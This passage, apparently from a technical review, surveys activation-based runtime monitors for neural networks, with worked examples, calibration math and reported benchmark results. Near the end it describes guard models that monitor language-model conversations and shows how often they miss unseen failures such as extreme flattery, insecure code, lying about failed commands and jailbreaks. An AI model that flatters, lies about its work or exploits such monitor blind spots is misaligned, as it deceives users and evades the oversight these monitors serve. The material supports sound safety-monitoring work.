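The cat neurons are uncorrelated, so the squared distance is the sum of each neuron's squared deviation divided by its variance. It is 0.4 + 32.0 = 32.4 for (2.5, 3) and 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 for (4, 1). All three stored vectors have a squared distance of 2.0, so (4, 1) is more unusual than any of them, which neither the box nor the separate ranges could show. The covariances matter when two neurons normally rise and fall together. A vector in which one is high and the other low can then pass a separate test on each neuron and still have a large Mahalanobis distance.

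Lee and colleagues tested the score on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. The false alarm rate was 5% throughout:

| Score | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With several layers combined | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With adjusted inputs | 92.3% | 98.3% |
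| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance accounts for only about a third of the improvement, so a monitor that uses only the formula above is unlikely to reach the 96.4% that made the method well known. The rest comes from adjusting the input and combining layers. To adjust an input, the monitor changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then measures the distance again. This separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly but requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network. To combine layers, the monitor adds up their scores with weights learned from validation data.

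### Distance to the nearest stored vectors

A monitor can also store the activation vectors themselves. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) divides every vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. It then treats an input as unfamiliar if the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector is too large. The method makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed.

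If the vectors are not divided by their lengths and k = 1, (2.5, 3) is 2.06 from its nearest neighbor and (4, 1) is only 1.00 from its nearest neighbor. The three stored vectors are each 1.41 from theirs, so this monitor would treat (4, 1) as normal, even though its Mahalanobis distance was larger than that of any stored vector.

Dividing a vector by its length preserves that order but discards the overall strength of the activations. The vectors (4, 1) and (40, 10) would get the same score because they have the same direction, although the second vector's values are ten times as large. If a builder looks inside the network because the softmax has lost this kind of information, they should check whether the monitor loses it too.

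| Method | Stored for "cat" | (2.5, 3) | (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, tolerance 0 | 10 and 11 | Accepted | Accepted |
| One box | 2 to 4 and 0 to 1 | Alarm | Accepted |
| Gaussian ranges | Two means, two standard deviations | 1 of 2 votes | 2 of 2 votes |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mean vector, covariance matrix | 32.4 | 3.5 (stored vectors: 2.0) |
| Distance to nearest neighbor | All three vectors | 2.06 | 1.00 (stored vectors: 1.41) |

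### The predicted class or the closest one

Monitors that use on/off patterns, boxes or the 2021 Gaussian ranges compare a new vector with the patterns of the class the network has chosen. The Mahalanobis monitor of Lee and colleagues measures the distance to the closest class, and the nearest-neighbor monitor searches the stored vectors of all classes. This difference strongly affects how well a monitor catches wrong answers.

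In the SelfChecker example, the network classified a 6 as a 1, although the activations in its later layers still matched 6. A box monitor in one of those layers would check the boxes for 1, find no match and raise an alarm. A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class would raise no alarm, because the image is a normal 6 and the distance is therefore small. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the distance without any class information detects unfamiliar inputs just as well as the original. A score that works without classes is poorly suited to detecting that the network has chosen the wrong class. This may be part of the reason the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance at finding wrong diagnoses in Anthony and Kamnitsas's breast ultrasound experiment.

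To catch errors, a monitor can measure an activation's distance to the predicted class, or raise an alarm when another class is closer. SelfChecker takes the second approach, using density estimates for each class at each layer. This approach probably helps less in the last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance there is about as accurate as the network's own answers, so the two classifiers must agree on most images.

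### Storing wrong answers as well

Guérin and colleagues got a small gain from leaving misclassified training images out of the box monitor, and the toy example shows why. If a dog image misclassified as a cat had the vector (2.5, 3.2), adding it would stretch the cat box far enough to let (2.5, 3) pass. Cheng and colleagues in 2018 and Henzinger and colleagues also left such images out, and Henzinger and colleagues reported that this reduced missed detections. Averages are less sensitive than boxes to a few bad examples, because one image can move a minimum or maximum a long way but hardly changes the mean of thousands.

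Some monitors keep the wrong answers separately and use them as a warning. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, draw one set of boxes around the images that the network correctly assigned to a class and another around those it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor has three verdicts:

- Accept, if the new vector lies only in a box of right answers.
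- Uncertain, if it lies in boxes of both kinds.
- Reject, if it lies in no box of right answers.

If the network had wrongly called two dogs "cat", with the vectors (3.5, 0.5) and (5, 2), the box of wrong answers would run from 3.5 to 5 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 2 in the second. The monitor would call the vector (4, 1) "uncertain" because it lies in both boxes, and would reject (2.5, 3) because it lies in neither. The boxes of wrong answers can only change an "accept" to an "uncertain", since the monitor rejects any vector outside all boxes of right answers anyway.

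Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself doesn't separate right from wrong answers in that layer. To tell how coarse the boxes are, Wu and colleagues divide the single box around all of a class's vectors into a grid of equal cells and count the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five vectors, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, a coverage of 28%, so clustering has removed most of the empty space. (The "resolution" in the name refers to this grid.)

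Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and tested them on equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures. Most of the boxes were too coarse, so the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the inputs they should have caught. Smaller clusters improved detection and, in most cases, eliminated the uncertain verdicts, but Wu and colleagues warn that this elimination can happen just because each box has shrunk to a single vector. The best setting differed between classes, so they recommend choosing one for each class.

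An accurate network makes few errors on its training data, which leaves few examples of wrong answers to store. This network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, leaving about 144 errors, or roughly 14 per class. A builder could collect more errors from labeled data outside the training set, and these would probably also be more typical of the errors the network makes in use.

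*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses the network's wrong answers only to set its alarm thresholds. For each class, it separates the training images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. Of the correctly classified images, it keeps those in the most densely populated regions, about 10% of the data, and discards the rest as less typical. It then calculates the distances among the kept images' activation vectors and the distances from those vectors to the misclassified images' vectors, and sets the class's threshold in the range where the two sets of distances overlap. SENA raises an alarm if the average distance from a new input's vector to all the kept vectors exceeds the threshold for the predicted class.

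Two of these choices are questionable. As its wrong answers for "cat", SENA stores cats that the network called something else. But the cat monitor runs only when the network answers "cat", so the errors it has to catch are other things mistaken for cats. Wu and colleagues store those errors instead, which fits the task better. The average distance is also a crude measure when a class has two separate groups of vectors. If equal numbers lie at 0 and at 10 on a single neuron, a new value of 0 has an average distance of 5, and so does a value of 5, where nothing is stored. The nearest-neighbor distance would be 0 for the first value and 5 for the second.

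Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with boxes and three output-based monitors in 38 experiments, counting an alarm as correct if the network's answer was wrong. They scored each monitor with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for random ones. With new classes, SENA and boxes each came first in eight of 16 experiments. With changed conditions such as blur or rotation, boxes had the best average rank (1.6, against 2.5 for SENA), and both raised many false alarms. The results varied widely, with SENA scoring 0.60 against 0.48 for boxes when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given house numbers, but 0.27 against 0.45 when a network trained on SVHN was given rotated house numbers.

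SENA therefore had no consistent advantage over boxes that store only right answers. It also differs from them in several other ways, so the experiments don't show whether storing wrong answers helps. Ferreira and colleagues also report that, on familiar data, the activation vectors of wrong answers can be very similar to those of right ones, sometimes more similar than the vectors of two right answers are to each other. This affects every method in this section, because no choice of shape or distance can separate vectors that overlap in this way.

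### Choosing layers and neurons

Most builders start with the last hidden layers. The usual argument, which Henzinger and colleagues state as an assumption, is that vectors close to the output are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. In the 2021 paper on Gaussian ranges, Hashemi and colleagues tested this with an MNIST network and digits it had not been trained on. Layer numbers count up from the input, and layer 8 is the last before the output:

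| Monitored layers | Detection rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 73.0% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 93.6% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 90.2% |

(The paper calls the share of alarms that are false the "false alarm rate". The table shows the remainder, which is the alarm precision.)

Layer 5 is clearly the worst, but later layers aren't always better than earlier ones. Wu and colleagues got their best results on MNIST from the output layer and on Fashion-MNIST mostly from the fourth-to-last layer, and they conclude that no general law predicts which layer will work best. Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers were often better than the final features for detecting unfamiliar photographs. This makes sense if the unfamiliar images differ in texture or detail, which later layers tend to discard.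 Anyone building a monitor therefore has to test several layers on labeled data that includes the kind of failure it is meant to catch.

Monitoring several layers increases both detections and false alarms if an alarm from any one layer is enough. If four layers each had a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be about 19%. The actual rate is lower because real layers flag some of the same inputs. In the table, adding layer 5 to the other three raises detection by half a point but lowers precision by more than two points. The weighted sum that Lee and colleagues use reduces this problem by giving a layer that doesn't help a weight near zero. Joining all the layers into one long vector would preserve the relations between them, but Henzinger and colleagues decided against it because clustering works poorly with so many dimensions.

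A monitor can watch only some of the neurons in a layer. Cheng and colleagues selected the neurons with the most effect on the score of the class in question, measured by the derivative of that score with respect to the neuron's value. For the layer just before the output, this derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the class, so the selection takes no extra calculation. Their 2023 tutorial describes another approach, which keeps only neurons that are always positive or always negative for a class before the ReLU is applied. A neuron that switches on and off at random within a class gives an on/off monitor no information and adds false alarms.

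### Memory and running time

The methods differ by a factor of more than a thousand in how much they store. The table shows approximate sizes for a layer of 512 neurons, ten classes and 50,000 training images, with four bytes per number:

| Method | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, one per class | Two limits per neuron and class | 41 kB |
| Gaussian ranges | Mean and standard deviation per neuron and class | 41 kB |
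| Mahalanobis distance | Ten class averages, one 512 × 512 matrix | 1.1 MB |
| On/off patterns as plain lists | One bit per neuron and image | 3.2 MB |
| SENA | A tenth of the activation vectors | 10 MB |
| Nearest neighbors | All activation vectors | 102 MB |

These sizes are not a problem for a server, but the larger ones may be for a small chip in a vehicle or camera. Clustering multiplies the box monitor's size by the number of clusters, but the monitor is still small.

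Cheng and colleagues first stored on/off patterns in binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a large set of bit patterns compactly and take at most one step per neuron to search. Building such a graph gets harder as neurons are added, so this storage format limits how many neurons can be monitored. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200, but Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop with only 84. For the 40-neuron MNIST layer, building the graph took 48 seconds and checking 10,000 images took 17 seconds. Boxes in four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check, although clustering the training vectors beforehand took more than two and a half minutes. According to the 2023 tutorial, a later system avoids the graphs by storing the patterns as plain lists and comparing a new one with all of them at once on a graphics processor.

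Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, and the monitors of Henzinger and colleagues took less than a millisecond per image. Approximate nearest-neighbor search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Lee and colleagues' method of adjusting inputs probably takes the most computation of these options, since it requires running the network again for every image.

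Wu and colleagues also warn that lower-precision arithmetic on the final device can push ordinary vectors just outside the box limits, which are exact values from the training run. A builder should record the reference patterns with the same version of the network, and on the same kind of hardware, that will be deployed.

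## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

A plain box monitor has built-in limits, but a monitor that computes a distance or another score also needs a threshold. The builder chooses it using a calibration set of familiar inputs that were not used to train the network or store the reference patterns. Inputs that were stored as reference patterns get unusually normal scores. For instance, a stored vector's nearest neighbor is itself, at a distance of zero. A threshold based on such scores would be too low, so new familiar inputs would raise too many alarms.

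If the monitor is meant to catch wrong answers, the calibration set should contain only inputs that the network classified correctly, so the builder needs labels to select them.

### From a quantile to a p-value

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. If higher scores are more suspicious and the target false alarm rate is 1%, the builder puts the threshold where about 1% of the scores lie above it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of n calibration scores, where α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, that is the 990th smallest, which leaves nine above it.

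The same rule can be written as a conformal p-value. (Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a guaranteed error rate to any score.) The p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p is at most 0.01. With 999 calibration inputs, this happens when no more than nine of them have a score as high as the new one.

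The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new input is familiar, it comes from the same source as the 999 calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm only if the score is among the top ten, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance of happening. Tied scores can only lower that chance. On average, at most 1% of familiar inputs therefore raise an alarm, for any network, layer or scoring method. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses the same bound for a monitor of specialized language models.

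With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm threshold of 0.01 requires at least 99 inputs. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm. Setting a separate threshold for each of the 43 types of traffic sign in GTSRB requires at least 99 inputs per type, or 4,257 in total.

The direction of the count is easy to get wrong. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as suspicious, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, print a formula that counts in the same direction, even though their higher scores mean less familiar inputs. This looks like a slip. As printed, the formula would give the most suspicious inputs the highest p-values.

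### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee says nothing about the detection rate. A monitor that gave every input a random score would also keep its false alarm rate at 1%, and it would catch 1% of the errors. Real scores do better, but often not by enough. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs missed between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones on the OpenOOD benchmark. (They call these misses "false positives".)

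The guarantee also lapses when the familiar data change. If a camera's lens gets dirty, new images no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and the false alarm rate can take any value. An operator might look for such a change by pooling the p-values of many inputs, but these all depend on the same calibration set, so their errors tend to be correlated. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, when the data had not changed. At a nominal error rate of 5%, it wrongly indicated a change in 20.5% of cases when there were three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. Suitably adjusting the cut-off corrects this.

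Even if nothing changes, the 1% false alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a builder has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can make the rate too high for as long as the monitor is in use. According to Novello and colleagues, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration inputs and ℓ is n + 1 times the cut, rounded down. For 999 inputs and a cut at 0.01, this is Beta(10, 990). Its mean is 1%, but the middle 90% of calibration sets give rates from about 0.5% to 1.6%, and about 46% of all sets give a rate above 1%.

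Novello and colleagues checked the formula on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, used a cut at 0.1, and measured each set's false alarm rate on the remaining images. The rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

A larger calibration set narrows the range of false alarm rates, to about 0.8% to 1.2% with 9,999 inputs. A builder who can't get more data can use a stricter cut, but the monitor will then miss more errors. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a cut that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, the builder has to lower the cut from 0.01 to 0.006 to be 90% sure that the rate stays below 1%.

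### Checking the rate on a small test

After setting the threshold, a builder will usually measure the false alarm rate on another labeled set, but a small set gives a very imprecise estimate. Suppose a test contains 200 right answers and two of them raise an alarm. The measured rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12% to 3.57%. At the lower rate, a test of this size would produce two or more false alarms only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate it would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For every 10,000 right answers in use, this interval corresponds to between 12 and 357 false alarms (see "Counting what false alarms cost in use").

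Twenty false alarms in 2,000 correct classifications would narrow the range for the true false-alarm rate to about 0.6% to 1.5%. No false alarms in 200 correct classifications is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%. These figures assume that the test inputs are independent. Two hundred consecutive video frames of the same street contain much less information than 200 separate photographs.

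Alarm precision and detection rates are often even less certain, because tests contain few alarms and few errors. In the traffic sign test by Cheng and colleagues, there were probably 11 alarms, and six were for wrong answers. That gives a precision of about 55%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 83%.

### Several monitors joined by "or"

When any one of several monitors can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up, as they do across layers. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three anomaly detectors, each calibrated to a false alarm rate of 5%, and accepts an input only if all three accept it. The paper notes that the 5% guarantee for each detector does not hold for the three combined. The combined rate can be anywhere from 5%, if all three always flag the same familiar inputs, to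 15%, if no two ever flag the same one.

To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, a builder can set each of the three monitors to a rate of 5%/3, or about 1.7%. This always keeps the combined rate within 5%, but it detects less than it could if the monitors mostly flag the same inputs. Merging the scores into one, for instance by taking the smallest of the three p-values, and calibrating the merged score on fresh familiar data is usually better because it automatically accounts for the overlap between the monitors.

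Separate thresholds for each class don't add up in this way if the monitor checks only the class the network has chosen, because each input is compared with only one threshold.

### Threats missing from the tuning data

A quantile threshold uses only familiar data. A builder who also has examples of failures could choose the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang and colleagues tested whether this helps against failures the builder did not foresee. They combined the three image datasets and two network designs used by Guérin and colleagues with four scores (Mahalanobis distance, boxes, softmax confidence and the energy score) to make 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time, again divided equally among new classes, degraded images and adversarial attacks.

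For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They always tested the result on separate familiar images mixed with the threat in question.

Tuning also requires a measure of success. Dang and colleagues began with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every test image. They therefore compared F1 after balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers in the tuning data with the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of right answers accepted. Using both measures with all four tuning sets produced 1,728 results.

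Tuning the threshold on the threat itself worked best. Adding the eight other threats made the result worse, and with those included, leaving out the actual threat made no difference. When the threat isn't known in advance, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. Dang and colleagues suggest that a broad mixture of threats spreads the scores too widely, because it ranges from strongly distorted images that the network still classifies correctly to nearly invisible changes that fool it.

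They illustrate this with the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial attack called FGSM. They picked this case because the tuning data made an especially large difference:

| Tuning data | Measure | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| With the threat itself | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% | 49.0% |
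| With other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 47.3% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% | 49.0% |
| With the threat itself | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% | 50.7% |
| With other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% | 56.8% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every row, because only the threshold differs.

Most of these false alarm rates would be unacceptable in practice. The g-mean gives equal weight to the detection rate and the acceptance rate for right answers, however rare errors are, so choosing a threshold by it can easily lead to a false alarm rate of 30%. When Dang and colleagues compared it with the usual rule of accepting 95% of right answers, the g-mean did better on the balanced measures, but the usual rule had higher precision and fewer false alarms. Where errors are rare, it seems more sensible to fix the false alarm rate first with a quantile, then measure the detection rate separately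 for each threat the builder can foresee.

The study also weakens the case for monitors in general. They are supposed to protect against unforeseen threats, but they worked best when the builder knew the threat in advance. Dang and colleagues point out that a builder with examples of a threat would normally add them to the network's training data.

### Widening the stored region

Some false alarms come from tiny changes in familiar inputs. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that slight changes in daylight set off the monitor for a network that picks waypoints for a vehicle on a laboratory race track. Cheng considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving.

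Cheng's solution is to store, for each training image, limits on the values that the monitored neurons could take if the image changed slightly. The builder chooses Δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel. An algorithm then calculates limits that each neuron's value is guaranteed to stay within. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its lowest possible value is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and its highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The algorithm uses these limits to calculate those of the next layer, and continues up to the monitored layer. The builder can instead apply Δ to the outputs of a later layer and start the calculation there.

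A box monitor then draws its box around these ranges instead of the single vectors. If small changes could move each neuron in the earlier cat example by up to 0.5, the box would grow from 2–4 and 0–1 to 1.5–4.5 and 0–1.5. The vector (4.3, 0.5) would now pass, while (2.5, 3) would still raise an alarm. In an on/off monitor, if a neuron's range includes values on both sides of the cut-off, the monitor accepts that neuron as either on or off.

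This proves that no input within Δ of a training image can raise an alarm. On the race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and Cheng describes the detection rate for darkness, ice and a construction site as roughly unchanged. But some monitors that reached a false alarm rate of 0% hardly ever raised an alarm. Widening the region can only reduce alarms, including justified ones, and the calculated ranges are often wider than necessary because the method treats a and b as independent and so allows for combinations that no real image produces. This excess can grow with every layer.

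The proof covers changes to training images, so a new familiar image that is not close to any of them can still cause a false alarm. It can also work against the builder. An adversarial image is often a training-like image with a tiny change, and if it lies within Δ of a training image, Cheng's monitor is guaranteed to accept it even when the network gets it wrong. A monitor with a separate region for each class could still catch it, because it would check the region of the wrongly chosen class. (A certificate that small changes cannot flip the network's label is a different guarantee, covered in "Checking a recommendation against the decision".)

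### Letting people correct the threshold

All the thresholds so far stay fixed after the builder has set them. In active monitoring, a person labels the inputs that the monitor flags, and the monitor learns from the labels. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, describe a version that builds on clusters and boxes. The monitor's score is roughly the factor by which a cluster's box would have to grow to include a new vector:

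d = max |c_i − v_i| / r_i, taken over all neurons i

where c is the cluster's center, v the new vector and r_i half the width of the box for neuron i. The monitor takes the smallest d among the clusters of the predicted class and raises an alarm if it exceeds that class's threshold, which starts at 1.

Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, an extended version of the paper, distinguish three possible outcomes when a person labels a flagged input. If it belongs to a new class, the system collects examples until there are enough to retrain a copy of the network. If the network has misclassified a known class, retraining can improve its accuracy. If the network was right, the alarm was false, and the monitor itself may need to change. It does so only when its alarm precision has fallen below 90%. It then recalculates the cluster centers and raises the threshold d* to

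d* + (d − d*) × (required samples / collected samples)

With twice as many collected samples as required, the threshold moves halfway to the distance of the falsely flagged input.

In the experiments, the networks initially knew about half of the classes, and the person could label only 5% of the data (10% for one dataset). These are the average precisions of the alarms:

| Dataset | Adaptive distance | Boxes | Softmax confidence |
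|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| GTSRB | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The adaptive monitor was the most precise and needed the fewest labels on four of the five datasets. But about half of all inputs initially came from new classes, so even random alarms would have been right about half the time. Precision would be much lower in a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes, a case Lukina and colleagues leave to future work. They also assume that someone who always knows the right label is available, which they acknowledge may not be true in medical imaging.

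A more serious weakness is that the person sees only flagged inputs. False alarms raise the threshold, but missed errors go unnoticed and so never lower it. Vishwakarma and colleagues solve this by having a person label every flagged input and a random 20% of the others. Each missed unfamiliar input found in the random sample counts five times, which gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate. The system starts by sending every input to the person and relaxes the threshold only when the estimated miss rate plus a margin for sampling error is below 5%.

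This takes a lot of labels. In a simulation where 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, the system processed 1,770 inputs on average before it could accept any without a person. With 2.5% unfamiliar inputs, it took 14,167. Both figures correspond to about 354 unfamiliar inputs. If only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, a person would have to label roughly 354,000 inputs before the monitor saved any work.

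The guarantee also assumes that the kind of unfamiliar input does not change. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the system to also learn a new score from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. In some tests, this increased the share of familiar inputs accepted by more than 40% while keeping misses below 5%. When harder unfamiliar images replaced the earlier ones, misses temporarily rose above 5%. The rise was larger than with a fixed score because the learned score had specialized in the earlier kind of image. Yamada and colleagues proved their guarantee for a more cautious variant than the one they tested.

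### Thresholds for monitors of language models

The same problems appear when language models act as classifiers. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested guard models, language models trained to classify conversations between a user and an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about failed software commands, so that the test failures would be new to the models. They set every threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The detection rate here is the share of unsafe conversations flagged.

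| Monitor (9-billion-parameter model) | Familiar unsafe conversations | Average over seven new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 38.8% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% |
| General model asked to rate conversations | 50.1% | 18.2% |

The last row shows how a few bad scores can make a quantile threshold ineffective. Feng and colleagues asked a general instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation complied with a set of principles, from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). The model occasionally rated safe conversations very low. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold had to be even lower, so it missed the many unsafe conversations rated above it. With 2,160 safe conversations in the calibration data, about 22 bad ratings are enough to push the threshold this low, however good the other ratings are. If the detection rate is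 low, a builder should therefore check the familiar inputs with the most suspicious scores before concluding that the scoring method is poor. Some of these inputs may have wrong labels or share a flaw that can be fixed.

For the second row, Feng and colleagues measured how far the guard model's last-layer activations were from those of safe training conversations. They added this distance to the guard model's own score and calibrated the sum, which keeps false alarms from adding up. In relative terms, the distance helped most on failures whose activations were clearly unlike the training data, but detection of these started near zero. For example, it rose from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code and from 2.8% to 8.5% for lying about software commands. The distance helped less with flattery, where the activations resembled those of familiar conversations. The largest gain in percentage points was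 on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where detection rose from 46.3% to 64.7%.

Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the monitors had not been trained on. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance monitor's stored data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate on the seven failures. This is an encouraging improvement from so little data, although 7.6% is still far above the 1% target. The benchmark contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so we don't know whether the repaired monitor would catch them or now treats anything in Swahili as normal.

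## Testing whether internal activations add anything to the network's own confidence

An activation monitor takes data and effort to build, because it needs stored reference patterns and a calibrated threshold. The softmax confidence and the logit margin come directly from the network's output, so the monitor is worth the effort only if it catches errors that these two scores miss. A builder can check this with a fairly simple test, but several details of the test can make a monitor look better than it is.

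### How to run the test

The test compares the network's own confidence, the internal score, and a combination of the two on the same labeled inputs. These inputs must not have been used to train the network, build the reference patterns or fit the combination. The most important result is how much the combination improves on the confidence alone. A weak internal score can help and a strong one can be useless, because the improvement depends on whether the score catches errors that the confidence misses.

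All the scores must come from the same trained network. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that some methods change how the network learns, and therefore which answers it gets wrong. A method that causes many obvious errors can then get a higher AUROC than one that prevents them. They prefer the AURC because it also reflects the network's accuracy. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer the AUROC because a more accurate network gets a lower AURC even if its confidence is no better at finding errors. This disagreement doesn't matter for a monitor attached to a finished network, since the accuracy is the same for every score. Whichever measure a builder uses, they should also compare detection rates at the false alarm rate the system can tolerate.

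The baseline should include both the softmax confidence and the logit margin, because they can rank answers differently when there are more than two classes. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have the same margin as logits of 5, 3 and 3, but the confidence is 86.7% for the first set and 78.7% for the second. With only two classes, the rankings are identical.

Rounding can weaken the softmax confidence without anyone noticing. In 32-bit arithmetic, logit margins of 18 and 30 both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two answers can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that the softmax confidence of a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit. A monitor could therefore appear to beat the confidence by several points only because of rounding. Converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the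 softmax avoids this.

A builder can combine the scores by fitting a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labeled data. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that earlier versions of the study went wrong by compressing 24,576 activation values and a handful of baseline features together before fitting the probe. The baseline features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined score was effectively the internal score alone. Kirin now compresses only the activations and adds the baseline features afterwards.

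Related inputs have to be kept together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe can recognize a patient, a street or a question instead of an error. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested language models on arguments with 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been held out once.

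The confidence interval should be calculated for the improvement itself, using the same groups. In a bootstrap, the builder randomly draws as many whole groups as the original data contains, with replacement, and recalculates the improvement. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is often wide. One of Kirin's tests had 735 answers but only 59 wrong ones, and the 95% interval for the improvement in AUROC spanned 0.115, so a test of that size can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.03.

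### Why overconfidence does not ruin a ranking

A network's softmax confidence can be a good baseline even though it is often too high, because a monitor only needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones.

Bernhardt and colleagues show in a simulation that poorly calibrated confidence can be as useful for finding errors as well-calibrated confidence. They compare two classifiers that give the same 10,000 answers. The first's confidence equals the actual chance of being right, which varies evenly from 0 to 1. The second's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so it is never below 0.9. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 for the first classifier and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC for finding errors is 0.82 for both. A threshold of 0.5 on the first flags the same answers as a threshold of 0.95 on the second.

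For the same reason, correcting the confidence values doesn't necessarily improve error detection. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant. Bernhardt and colleagues state that this has no effect on finding errors, which is strictly true only with two classes. With more classes, the constant changes how much the less likely ones count, which can change how some inputs rank by confidence.

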